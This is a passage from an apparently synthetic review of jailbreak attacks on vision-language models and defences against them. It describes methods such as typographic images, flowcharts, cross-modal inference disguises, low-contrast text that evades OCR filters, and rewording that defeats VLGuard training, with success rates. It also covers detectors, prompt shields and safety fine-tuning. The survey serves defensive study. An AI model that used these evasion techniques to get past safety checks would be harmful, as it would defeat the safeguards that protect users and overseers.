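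Wei and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows about the defence JRS-Rem can design around it. They gave the attacker full access to both LLaVA and JRS-Rem. The attacker replaced the top quarter of each picture with a patch computed to make LLaVA agree to the request while keeping the shift below the threshold. At most 14% of 100 requests succeeded, compared with 12% for a patch made without knowledge of the defence.

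That result is encouraging, but the attack was not strong. With no defence, requests with the ordinary patch succeeded 79% of the time, while the unpatched HADES pictures had reached 85% on the full set, so the patch apparently added nothing to pictures that already worked.

### What the interventions prove

Most research on this question finds correlations between patterns in the hidden states and forbidden answers, but these patterns could be side effects rather than causes. Wei and colleagues went further by editing the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B without changing its inputs or weights.

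Removing half of the shift lowered the attack success rate on HADES from 85% to 46%, and removing all of it lowered the rate to 12%. Removing a component of the same size in a random direction left the rate at 84%. The reverse experiment used harmful requests that LLaVA had refused. Pushing the hidden states along the jailbreak direction made the model answer 68% to 80% of them, depending on the strength of the push. Random pushes of the same size made it answer at most 1.6%.

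This is good causal evidence that a hidden state's position along the direction affects whether LLaVA refuses. The direction also generalizes across subjects. When Wei and colleagues calculated it from a single HADES category, such as self-harm, it protected against the other four about as well as the original direction did.

The interventions don't show which explanation is right. Pushing a model towards refusal could work even if the model had never recognised the harm. The controls used random directions, so they can't show whether the jailbreak direction is more than the refusal direction reversed. If the two are just opposites, a separate jailbreak state adds nothing to the explanation.

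A comparison with ShiftDC, Zou and colleagues' defence, gives some support to the view that failure to recognise harm is not the main problem. ShiftDC corrects hidden states along a direction that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. In Wei and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, it lowered the attack success rate on HADES only from 85% to 73%. When the harmful words were moved into the picture, where failed recognition should matter most, it lowered the rate from 67% to 60%. However, a direction calculated from refused and answered requests has an advantage at turning answers into refusals, whatever caused the original failure.

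### Dangerous concepts and a weak refusal signal

All of these requests state the harm in words, either in the text or in the picture. Azulay and colleagues did an analysis, which they call preliminary, of requests that don't, using their replaced-object pictures, such as the lemonade stall with the banana.

The first probe measured how closely Qwen3-VL-32B's hidden states aligned with a refusal direction calculated for the model at each layer. In the late layers, alignment was strongest for harmful typed prompts and weaker for pictures of harmful objects. It almost disappeared when a harmless object replaced the harmful one.

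The signal is weaker for harmful pictures than for harmful text, which is consistent with the cross-modal alignment gap. However, the signal can nearly disappear without pictures, since it was also very weak in the text-only control.

The signal might also be weak simply because the model often didn't understand the pictures. In Azulay and colleagues' jailbreak tests, Qwen3-VL-32B misunderstood them in about 63% of its attempts. A model that hasn't worked out what the banana stands for has no reason to refuse, and the measurement averages over all the prompts, including the ones it misunderstood. Comparing only the prompts that the model understood and answered would be more informative.

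The second probe, the logit lens, searches for concepts in the hidden states. A model normally turns its final hidden state into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same step to earlier layers, showing which words the model would rate most likely if it stopped at that layer. Azulay and colleagues used it on Qwen3-VL-8B with 20 pairs of original and altered pictures, asking the model to name the object in one word.

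With the altered pictures, words for the dangerous object remained prominent in the middle and later layers, while words for the harmless replacement faded and recovered only at the end. In the lemonade example, "lemonade" would still be readable in those layers even though the model answers "banana". In maps of the picture, harmless words were strongest on the replacement object, while dangerous words were often strongest on the things around it.

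Azulay and colleagues suggest that the model infers the dangerous meaning from context, but that this meaning doesn't reach the refusal mechanism in time. But they used different models and tasks for the two probes, so they haven't shown a readable concept and a weak refusal signal in the same response. Representing an object also isn't the same as recognising a forbidden request. For example, a model can represent the lemonade in a glass without detecting that the user wants the recipe.

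Outside researchers can't run these probes on commercial models, so they can't check whether a weak refusal signal explains Claude Haiku 4.5's vulnerability to the drawn symbol code.

### Official documents and attention

In *MMJailBench*, Wang and colleagues looked for an internal reason why authorisation documents raise jailbreak success rates more than pictures of something dangerous. They studied Gemma 3 12B, which gave forbidden answers to 72% of requests with the documents and 65% with the dangerous pictures. The model's hidden states for the two kinds of picture grew further apart in the later layers, most sharply at layer 42. A direction calculated from some pairs of pictures also separated the two kinds in new pairs, in every subject area.

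Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that authority has a common internal effect. But every pair contrasts a form with a photograph of a weapon, and any model that can tell the two apart should represent them differently. The direction may therefore represent "document" and have nothing to do with permission. Adding it to the hidden states of refused requests, as Wei and colleagues did with theirs, would test whether it makes the model comply.

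At layer 42, the model also attended less to the harmful words in the request when the picture was a document. That might weaken a refusal, but it might make no difference, because information about the words can reach the last token through other tokens and earlier layers.

Yan and colleagues use attention to explain how COMET's assessment criteria work. When the criteria were added, the model's attention moved from being spread over the objects in the picture to the criteria and the parts of the picture that imitate a testing dashboard. They interpret this as a switch from checking the objects for danger to following instructions.

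The attention maps are consistent with that explanation, but they would probably look similar even if the model had no safety check. The criteria add a large table of text that the model has to read to do the task. Because attention weights add up to one, attention to the table leaves less for everything else. Replacing the criteria with an equally long table on an irrelevant subject would show whether the loss of attention to the objects is enough to change the answer.

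### When the model has to infer the request

Attacks that require inference may avoid refusal for a different reason than simpler attacks do. Yan and colleagues compared the vectors for COMET's inputs with those for known harmful and harmless examples, and found them close to the harmless ones. In an earlier plot, finished HIMRD attacks, which leave the model only a gap to fill, were close to forbidden requests. Perhaps a model detects the forbidden request in a HIMRD attack but answers it anyway, and fails to detect the one in a COMET attack. However, the two plots come from different models, and Yan and colleagues computed their vectors with Qwen3-VL-30B, which they did not attack.

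Timing further complicates the comparison. Wei and colleagues, Azulay and colleagues and Wang and colleagues all focus on hidden states from before the answer begins, which makes sense when the request is typed or written in the picture. But COMET and the disguises with replaced objects lead the model to infer the request as it writes, so it may detect the harm only several sentences into its answer. JRS-Rem could miss such a request for the same reason, because it makes its correction before the first word. Tracking the refusal signal through the whole answer, with a plain and an inferred version of the same request on one model, would show whether the model detects the harm too late or not at all.

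## Defences that check or rewrite the input

JRS-Rem edits hidden states, so only someone who runs the model can use it. Many other defences only check or rewrite the message before the model answers it, so they can also protect a model whose weights are secret. Chen and colleagues' survey distinguishes these input defences from checks on the response and from fine-tuning. Each input defence assumes that attacks have something in common, for example that the forbidden words are legible or that a small change to the picture breaks the attack.

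### Reading the words in a picture

The obvious defence against text in an image is to extract it and pass it to a text filter, as OpenAI did for GPT-4V. Gong and colleagues tried this on FigStep's images. EasyOCR, a free text-recognition program, read the text in 89% of them, but the filters did worse. Llama-2-7B-Chat, used as a classifier, flagged only 40% of the extracted texts as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30%.

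FigStep's three expert-advice topics explain part of this, because a filter for dangerous content wouldn't be expected to block them. But even if every text the filters caught came from the other seven topics, they would have caught only 57% and 43% of the texts on those topics.

Attackers can also write text that a model reads more easily than the text-recognition tool does. Gong and colleagues made a version of FigStep in which the letters have nearly the same colour as the background. It was slightly less effective than ordinary FigStep on all three open models they tried, but on GPT-4V it raised the success rate from 34% to 52%. Cutting the picture into pieces raised it to 70%. OpenAI's check had apparently been stopping some of the ordinary pictures, and both variants got around it.

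### Noise and altered copies

Random noise might ruin a picture with computed pixel changes, because the attack depends on exact colour values. FigStep's pictures are much harder to ruin because they show large black letters on a white background. When Gong and colleagues added heavy noise to them, the success rate fell from 90% to 86% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 76% on CogVLM, and stayed at 92% on LLaVA. The noise also caused each model to get one or two more answers wrong on a set of 30 ordinary questions about pictures.

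JailGuard uses the fragility of attacks to detect them instead of trying to break them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, assume that a small change to an attack often makes it fail, while an ordinary question gets much the same answer after the change. For pictures, the defence makes copies by rotating the image, blurring it or reducing its number of colours. It then runs the model on every copy and compares the answers. If rᵢ is the answer to copy i, JailGuard raises an alarm when

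max over i, j of D(rᵢ, rⱼ) > θ,

where D measures how far apart two answers are in meaning. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) gives the default settings as eight copies and a threshold θ of 0.025 for pictures. An altered photograph that extracts the lemonade recipe from two copies and a refusal from the other six would set off the alarm. A photographed receipt should produce the same total eight times. But an attack that works on all eight copies looks as stable as the receipt.

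JailGuard tested its image version on MiniGPT-4 with 400 attacks and 600 harmless inputs. Half of the attacks were pictures with altered pixels, and half were pictures of written words. The best accuracy was 82.9%, which is 22.9 percentage points higher than a detector would score on this mixture by never raising an alarm. The 82.9% is probably a little high, because the test used the whole dataset, including the 70% that had been used to choose the alterations and the threshold.

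False alarms are a bigger problem. JailGuard caught 78% of the attacks and had an accuracy of 79.5%, averaged over the different ways of altering pictures. This implies false alarms on about 19% of the harmless inputs. The test set had two attacks for every three harmless inputs, which the team describes as a simulation of real traffic, but attacks on a public service are surely much rarer. If one input in a thousand were an attack, JailGuard would raise about 250 false alarms for every attack it caught.

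JailGuard also multiplies the computation needed for each message by the number of copies it makes, although four copies worked nearly as well as eight. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may fail on types of attack they did not test.

### Describing the picture in words

ECSO, short for *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tries to turn the picture into something that text safety training already covers. Gou, Chen and colleagues first tested five open models on 1,110 forbidden typed requests, each paired with a harmless picture. Four of the models gave a harmless answer only about 20% of the time with the picture attached, but all five did so nearly 100% of the time without it. The models were much better at judging answers than at withholding harmful ones. LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V correctly classified more than 95% of a set of 1,000 answers, half of them harmful.

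ECSO combines the two findings. The model answers as usual, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user receives that answer. Otherwise, the model describes the image with the user's question in mind and answers again using only the question and the description, with an added instruction to be harmless and ethical.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ECSO cut the share of harmful answers from 52% to 10% for MM-SafetyBench's images of lettering and from 51% to 14% for its images that combine lettering with an illustration. (The starting rates are averages of the paper's results by subject, and differ from the averages printed in the paper.) These figures cover eight of the benchmark's 13 subjects. Gou and colleagues left out the other five because even text-only models handled them badly, and a defence that relies on text safety training can't be expected to do well where that training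 is weak.

Removing the picture, the step ECSO is named for, seems to explain little of its benefit in one of the paper's tests. On the 1,110 typed requests, ECSO raised LLaVA's rate of harmless answers from about 20% to 91.8%. The rate was still 85.6% when the model kept the picture and also received the description. Removing the picture accounts for only about 6 of the 71 points gained, so the rest must come from the self-check, the description and the instruction to be ethical. Gou and colleagues found that removing the picture mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the picture contains the forbidden words.

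ECSO has little effect on ordinary use. The five models wrongly flagged their own answers as harmful on 0% to 4.6% of the questions in three standard benchmarks. Their scores barely changed, because after a false alarm the model answers again instead of refusing.

Rewriting the image as text helps much less against a cross-modal reasoning attack. A faithful description of the lemonade photograph mentions lemons, sugar and a jug of water, and a text-trained model hasn't learned to refuse any of these. Describing the objects in COMET's picture would give the model something close to COMET's restated text, which often succeeded without a picture. Gou and colleagues acknowledge that any deficiency in the language model's own safety mechanism limits ECSO.

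### Asking the model to look first

Prompt shields are based on the idea that the model would refuse if it inspected the message before starting on the task. In 2023, Gong and colleagues tested a simple one, an added instruction to check the image for harmful text. FigStep's success rate fell from 82% to 64% on CogVLM and from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4, but did not change on LLaVA.

AdaShield, which Wang, Liu and colleagues published in 2024, is a more developed shield with two versions. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) writes the fixed version as

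Q′ = P ⊕ Q,

where Q is the user's text, P is a hand-written safety instruction and ⊕ means that one is placed before the other. The instruction tells the model to check the picture and the text, to refuse if it finds something unsafe, and otherwise to answer normally.

In the adaptive version, a second language model uses a small set of malicious examples to rewrite P repeatedly, building a pool of instructions suited to different attacks. For each new message, the defence picks the instruction whose examples are most similar to that message. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), it can leave the instruction out when a message resembles none of the malicious examples, which should reduce over-refusal.

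Both versions work well when the forbidden words are visible. *MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested them on six open models against the MM-SafetyBench attack, whose mean success rate fell from 22% to 3.5% with the fixed shield and to 2% with the adaptive one. On LLaVA-1.5, where Gong and colleagues' instruction had no effect on FigStep, the fixed shield cut the MM-SafetyBench rate from 27% to 1.5%. The two tests used different attacks, but the instructions also differed, so a shield's wording may matter as much as the idea behind it.

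### Four defences against flowcharts

Zhang and colleagues tested four defences against the same flowcharts in the FC-Attack paper, so the results can be compared directly. One of the four, Llama Guard 3 Vision, is a guard model from Meta that checks whether the picture and text, taken together, are safe. The success rates in the table count an attack as successful if any of the three chart layouts works.

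| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 Vision | JailGuard | Fixed AdaShield | Adaptive AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 28% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 84% | 86% | 12% | 4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 92% | 78% | 80% | 22% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 90% | 82% | 82% | 10% | 6% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 90% | 80% | 78% | 4% | 2% |
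| Mean | 58.6% | 51.7% | 51.4% | 6.9% | 1.7% |

Each of the two detectors stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The fixed shield stopped 88% of them, and the adaptive shield stopped 97%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the detectors recognise visual content better than words in a picture. That could be true of the guard model, but it doesn't fit JailGuard, which compares answers rather than checking for harmful content. A flowchart in large type probably stays readable after blurring and rotation, just as FigStep's lettering did after noise was added. The test may also have put JailGuard at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues ran its copies on MiniGPT-4 rather than on the model under attack. An old model that can't follow a flowchart might give eight equally unhelpful answers, with too little difference between them for JailGuard to detect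 the attack.

The scoring understates how well both detectors work on single charts, because a request counts as stopped only if the detector catches every layout that works. On Qwen2-VL, where each layout alone succeeded at least 84% of the time, the guard model stopped 4 of the 45 successful requests. If it always gave the same result for all three layouts of a request, it caught about 9% of the charts. If its results for the three were independent, it caught about 45%, because 0.45³ is roughly 0.09. Even 45% is poor for charts that state the forbidden request in plain words. The test dates from early 2025, so it shows little about newer guard models.

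The shields have a price, which Zhang and colleagues measured with MM-Vet, the test of general visual skills.

| Model | No defence | Fixed AdaShield | Adaptive AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.0 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.0 | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8 | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.2 | 58.2 | 59.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 38.8 | 37.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.0 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
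| InternVL-2.5 | 53.1 | 31.9 | 36.7 |

The mean loss on MM-Vet is 8.6 points with the fixed shield and 6.4 with the adaptive one, so the more effective defence also lowered scores less on average. The loss varies widely between models. LLaVA-NeXT lost 2 points and gained complete protection against this attack. GPT-4o mini lost 9 points while blocking five requests out of 50, a trade-off few developers would accept. InternVL-2.5 lost 16 points with the adaptive shield and 21 with the fixed one, which cut its score on questions that need outside knowledge from 43 to 16. MM-Vet doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers, so these losses could come from over-refusal or from a long instruction that distracts the model.

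### COMET under a fixed shield

A shield should help less when the input contains nothing suspicious. The earlier tests of IDEATOR, and of MML with substituted words, suggested this. Yan and colleagues tested the fixed version of AdaShield against COMET and against CS-DJ, which hides written questions among unrelated photographs.

| Model | COMET | COMET with shield | CS-DJ | CS-DJ with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
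| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94% | 89% | 26% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 93% | 40% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL | 98% | 92% | 22% | 13% |
| Mean | 97% | 93% | 40% | 30% |

(The paper's text gives lower averages for CS-DJ, which are those for Qwen3-VL alone.)

With the shield in place, COMET lost only 4 points on average. Its innocent pictures may explain this, but the shield's instruction may also have little effect on some models, whatever the attack. Against CS-DJ, whose questions are written in legible words, the shield stopped nearly everything on GPT-4.1 mini but made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Running FigStep under the same shield on the same four models would show how much of COMET's resistance comes from the attack rather than the models.

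Allowing five attempts per question may also hide some of the shield's effect. If any success counted and the attempts were independent, success rates of 97% and 93% would correspond to about 50% and 41% on a single attempt. The drop would then be about nine percentage points instead of four, but the defence would still be weak.

Yan and colleagues didn't test the adaptive shield or a guard model, so their result doesn't show that input checks fail in general. An adaptive shield might do better than the fixed version if its pool included COMET examples. Otherwise it could do worse, because it can leave out the instruction when a message doesn't resemble a known attack.

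### Why two separate checks are not enough

Suppose a developer checks the text and the picture separately, and blocks the message if either check flags a problem. A user then sends the photograph of lemons, sugar and water with the question about a summer drink.

The text check has to pass the question because other users send the same words with a photograph of tea leaves and mint, and the image check has to pass the photograph because other users send it to ask how much sugar is in the bag. The question and the photograph therefore also pass when they arrive together. Making either check more accurate doesn't help, because each check already classifies its half correctly. The developer can only block the combination by blocking one half everywhere, which means refusing everyone who photographs lemons or asks about summer drinks.

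Adding the suspicion scores of an attack's two halves, instead of requiring one check to raise an alarm, helps only if the halves look at least a little suspicious. Yan and colleagues say such attacks explicitly aim to make each half look harmless to checks of this kind, and COMET's pictures did get past DALL-E 3's safeguards.

The argument doesn't apply to FigStep or flowchart attacks, where one half of the input contains the whole request. A better text reader and a better filter could in principle stop both attacks.

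### What a joint check has to work out

A check that receives both the picture and the text can avoid this problem, but doesn't always. Llama Guard 3 Vision receives both and still missed most of the flowcharts. The fixed AdaShield also tells the model to consider the picture and the instruction as a whole, but it does so before the model has worked out what the user wants. At that point, a COMET message still consists of harmless facts and objects.

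To catch the lemonade message, a check would have to identify the objects, work out which of them "these things" refers to, infer which drink they make, and compare that drink with the list of forbidden recipes. The target model makes the same inferences to answer the message so, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's argument, a guard much weaker than the target will miss requests that the target understands.

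Unlike the target model, a guard doesn't have to carry out the task, so it could first restate the user's request in one plain sentence and then pass that sentence to an ordinary text filter. ECSO's experiments give some reason for optimism, since models that readily produced harmful answers could usually recognise them as harmful. But judging a finished answer is easier than inferring a request from clues, and the attacker's story or contest might mislead the guard too.

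A guard that infers users' intentions would require running a second capable model on every message, and it would introduce a new kind of false alarm. It will sometimes infer the wrong intention. For example, it may assume that someone who photographs lemons, sugar and water wants to make lemonade, when they want lemon sorbet. The more readily the guard draws conclusions, the more often it will block people who meant nothing forbidden.

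A fair test of such a guard would reuse the same pictures and questions in different combinations. The guard should block the question about a summer drink when it comes with the photograph of lemons, but allow it with the tea leaves. It should also allow the photograph of lemons with the question about the bag of sugar. A guard that has only learned to block pictures of lemons would block this last pair, and the test would count that as a false alarm. Chen and colleagues list defences that work across picture and text among the field's future directions.

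## Safety training on images and checks on the answer

An input check has to infer what the user wants before the model answers. Developers can instead train the model itself on forbidden requests that come with pictures, so that the network that interprets a request also learns to refuse it. They can also check the answer, because a usable lemonade recipe has to mention lemons, sugar and water no matter how the user disguised the question.

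### What learning to see costs a language model

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) first measured how much safety a language model loses when it becomes part of a VLM, then built a remedy. They gave the same text-only requests to VLMs and to the language models underlying them. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered none of the plain harmful instructions in AdvBench, while MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, answered 19%. On another set of unsafe questions, Vicuna-7B answered 9.5%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on it, answered 26.5%.

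Some of the damage came from the training data. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data as unsafe, including sexual material and jailbreak prompts. Zong and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B without them, which recovered between a fifth and just over half of the lost safety, depending on the test. Even harmless training on pictures apparently makes a model lose some of its refusals, so developers have to retrain it to refuse.

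### VLGuard: three thousand examples

Zong and colleagues' dataset, VLGuard, has about 3,000 training examples built from 2,000 images. For each of the 1,023 harmless images, GPT-4V wrote a harmless instruction and a forbidden one, with a suitable response to each. For each of the 977 harmful images, it wrote one instruction and an explanation of why the image is harmful.

The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the written response. In general form, it minimises

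L = L_unsafe + γ · L_ordinary,

where L_unsafe is the loss on forbidden requests, L_ordinary is the loss on normal tasks, and γ sets the balance between them. Developers can mix VLGuard into a model's original training data or use it afterwards, together with 5,000 ordinary examples. The second option took less than an hour on two graphics processors for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Zong and colleagues compared VLGuard with a text-only safety dataset, adding the same 5,000 ordinary examples to each. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B complied.

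| Safety data | FigStep | Forbidden instruction typed with a harmless picture | Typed request that demands an agreeable opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 87.5% | 78.3% |
| Text only | 87.0% | 85.1% | 8.9% |
| VLGuard | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.1% |

The text-only data worked very well on typed requests and did almost nothing against FigStep, as the cross-modal alignment gap predicts. More surprisingly, it also barely helped in the middle column, where the forbidden instruction was typed and the picture was harmless. The picture may not be the only reason, because the requests in the two typed columns also differ in subject and wording. Still, the result suggests that refusals learned without pictures can fail even when the harmful words stay in the text.

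VLGuard also made the model more cautious with harmless questions. Zong and colleagues tested this with XSTest, which includes 250 safe questions that look alarming, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91% of them before the training and 81% afterwards. When the training left out the 5,000 ordinary examples, it answered only 42%. The fall to 81% is less worrying than it looks, because LLaVA's high starting rate was partly a side effect of its lost safety. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, had answered only 74%. But XSTest has no pictures, so it doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmless questions about alarming photographs.

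### SPA-VL: choosing between two answers

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead used preferences between answers, in a dataset more than thirty times as large. Each of its 100,788 examples has an image, a question and two answers. The answers came from 12 models, and GPT-4V chose the preferred one in each pair for harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time.

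A preferred answer only has to be the better of the two. An automatic judge still flagged 12% of the preferred answers as unsafe, compared with 42% of the rejected ones. The training therefore teaches a comparison and doesn't treat any single answer as ideal. One of the methods Zhang and colleagues used, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β · [Δ_model − Δ_reference]),

where Δ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and the reference is a frozen copy of the model from before the training. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the copy does. The constant β controls how strongly the loss reacts to that difference, and σ is the same kind of S-shaped function as in GAMBIT's formula.

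On MM-SafetyBench, DPO cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's mean attack success rate from 20.5% to 0.6%, and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, cut it to 0.45%. On images of text, DPO cut the rate from 22.6% to 0.6%.

Safety training worked much better when the answers came from a mix of safe and unsafe models. Zhang and colleagues trained models on about 10,000 examples each, then tested them with typed requests that told the model to begin its answer agreeably. These requests succeeded 65% of the time when the training answers came from only the three safest models, 61% when they came from only the five least safe, and 6.5% when they came from all 12. Answers from models with similar safety levels make poor training pairs, because two polite refusals differ too little and two harmful answers include no good example to prefer.

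The size of the improvement on typed requests is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report that the original LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 98% of plain AdvBench instructions, but Zong and colleagues measured 6% on what should be the same model. The scoring rule probably doesn't explain the gap, because Zong and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which usually raises the rate. The two groups may have formatted their prompts differently. Zhang and colleagues also found that helpfulness scores rose with more training data, but they tested general helpfulness, which is a poor measure of over-refusal.

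### A model that learned the wording

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the safety gained from VLGuard depended on how the training questions happened to begin. FigStep's fall from 90% to zero may therefore overstate how much of the problem VLGuard solves.

Suppose nearly every forbidden lemonade question in the training data begins with "please" and almost no harmless question does. The model can then do well in training by refusing anything that begins with "please". If it learns to do this, it will answer a request for the recipe that leaves out the word and refuse a question about the weather that starts with it.

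VLGuard has this kind of imbalance. One question word opens more than 80% of its harmless questions, and another opening word occurs only in forbidden ones. Chen and colleagues reworded forbidden questions to begin with the word typical of harmless ones, and harmless questions to begin with the word typical of forbidden ones. They counted an attack on a forbidden question as a success if any of three rewordings worked, but tried only one rewording of each harmless question.

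| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Forbidden questions answered, original wording | Forbidden questions answered, reworded | Harmless questions refused, original wording | Harmless questions refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Trained on VLGuard | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

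The VLGuard model's 55% is partly due to the three tries. The rate was 25% with one rewording and approached 90% with many more than three. But retrying can't explain the whole effect, because rewordings without the crucial opening word remained ineffective. Chen and colleagues also counted any answer related to the forbidden question as unsafe, so the 55% may include some harmless replies.

In the last column, changing the opening of harmless questions raised the refusal rate from 4.5% to 92%, although their meaning stayed the same. The original 4.5% rate also didn't hold on other harmless questions. The VLGuard model refused 69% of those from SPA-VL without any rewording, compared with 15% for LLaVA before the training.

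VLGuard's design may have encouraged the shortcut. Each harmless image appears twice, once with an instruction the model should answer and once with one it should refuse. This sensibly prevents the model from deciding based on the image alone, but it leaves the text as the only difference between the two cases, and it is much easier for the model to learn to react to an opening word than to recognize the intention behind a request.

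Reworded questions still succeeded less often after the safety training than before it. Chen and colleagues also tried GCG, the search for odd-looking text, which succeeded 73% of the time on the original LLaVA and 5.5% on the VLGuard model. This was a fairly weak attack, because they computed the added text from a single example on the original model. Still, a developer who had tested only with GCG would have concluded that the model was robust, even though changing how a question began was enough to break it.

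### Unlearning instead of refusing

The two unlearning methods in the table avoid written refusals altogether. They replace L_unsafe in the training formula with a term that disrupts the model's handling of harmful material. For RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, this term is

‖M(x) − c · v‖²,

where x is a harmful example, M(x) is its vector in one of the model's middle layers, v is a fixed random vector and c sets its length. Training pulls the vectors for harmful examples towards v until they no longer carry useful meaning. The other method, NPO (negative preference optimisation), lowers the probability of the harmful data relative to the original model.

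Neither method gives the model a label to associate with an opening word, and both held up much better than VLGuard training when Chen and colleagues reworded the questions. RMU lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on four standard visual question-answering tests by between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points.

Another problem with unlearning is that the model may give irrelevant replies instead of refusing. After RMU, the model openly refused only 5% of forbidden questions and gave irrelevant replies to 94%. Someone who asked for the lemonade recipe might get a few sentences about gardening. An innocent user who gets a refusal can at least tell that the model misjudged the question. The over-refusal figures in the table count only refusals, so they would leave out harmless questions that received irrelevant replies. The small losses on the standard tests suggest that such replies aren't common for ordinary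 pictures, but those tests contain few questions that resemble harmful ones.

How well unlearning works also depends on which examples developers select. On forbidden questions from SPA-VL, the unlearning method RMU cut the attack success rate only from 46% to 18%, a slightly smaller drop than VLGuard training produced. But rewording the questions then raised the rate by only 5 points.

### Writing down the safety decision first

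Some newer methods train a model to write out an assessment of the request before it answers. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He et al., 2026) divides this assessment into three stages. The model first describes the picture, then considers what the user wants and whether a policy forbids it, and finally decides how to respond. At each stage it writes short labelled notes, which the paper calls virtual tools, although the model doesn't run any outside program.

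For the photograph of lemons, sugar and water, the notes will probably restate the request in plain words, as an input guard would need, before the model gives any instructions.

The dataset has 31,654 examples, including 1,000 for testing, and the training has three steps. Supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 examples teaches the format. DPO on 18,654 pairs teaches the model to prefer sound notes to deliberately damaged ones, for instance with a missing step. In the last step, the model writes four responses to each of another 6,000 requests and receives a reward for each:

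R = 0.1 · format + 0.2 · depth + 0.7 · quality.

The training makes a response more likely if it scores above the average of the four responses. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, rates the quality of each response. If it rates a response as not safe enough, the quality reward depends only on the safety score and stays low, so being helpful can't raise it.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from early 2025, with this method and with several others. Two of the others, TIS and SaFeR-VLM, both from 2025, also train the model to reason about safety. GPT-5-mini rated the answers on five safety benchmarks. The safety and helpfulness columns give the share of answers with the highest rating, so they are not attack success rates. General ability is the mean accuracy on five other tests.

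| Training | Safety | Helpfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 52.9% | 66.4% |
| VLGuard | 68.7% | 8.4% | 52.0% |
| SPA-VL | 63.0% | 51.2% | 63.6% |
| SaFeR-VLM | 76.6% | 47.1% | 61.1% |
| TIS | 81.0% | 61.5% | 57.4% |
| SaFeR-ToolKit | 86.3% | 80.8% | 66.8% |

The new method did best in every column. The benchmarks contain harmful questions as well as harmless ones, and a short refusal probably earns a low helpfulness rating even when it is right, so VLGuard's 8.4% for helpfulness doesn't mean that the model refused 92% of harmless questions. SaFeR-ToolKit's answers often combine a refusal with lawful advice, which suits this scoring. Xu and colleagues describe VLGuard's result as consistent with over-refusal, but measuring over-refusal would require a separate set of harmless questions that look alarming.

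VLGuard's 14-point loss of general ability also conflicts with Zong and colleagues' results, in which LLaVA lost almost nothing. The base models differ, and the amount of ordinary training data may differ too. SaFeR-ToolKit's stable average is good evidence that the model didn't start refusing everyday questions about pictures.

Two further experiments on the smaller 3-billion-parameter model help to explain where the gains came from. After supervised training alone, the model with all three stages got the top safety rating on 65.9% of answers. Without the stage that describes the picture, the model got that rating on 64.7% of answers and scored 3 points higher on helpfulness. Describing the picture added very little to safety, perhaps because the harm in most of the benchmark questions is clear from their text, or because the model uses the picture in the later stages anyway.

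In the other experiment, Xu and colleagues varied the reward. Rewarding the format and the quality of the answer raised safety from 70.8% to 82.3%. Adding rewards for the depth and quality of the notes raised it to 84.4%, so most of the safety gain in this step came from practising on new requests and receiving a score for the answer. The rewards for the notes had a larger effect on helpfulness, raising it from 62.7% to 71.1%.

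The method is promising against requests that a model has to infer, because the model states the user's intention before acting on it. But the main experiments don't test it on any attack type left out of training, or against COMET or MML. The training data also draws on JailBreakV-28K, an existing collection of jailbreaks. An attacker's story could mislead the written assessment as well as the answer, much as GAMBIT's contest gives a model a reason to continue. The depth reward is zero for fewer than three notes, which encourages the model to write a safety assessment even when asked how many apples are in a bowl.

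Reasoning does not make a model safer by itself. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports that earlier research found higher jailbreak rates after developers trained multimodal models to reason. It presents steering only the first few reasoning steps as a way to restore safety without harming the reasoning. An older remedy adds a fixed safety phrase of eight tokens.

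### Old disguises and new ones

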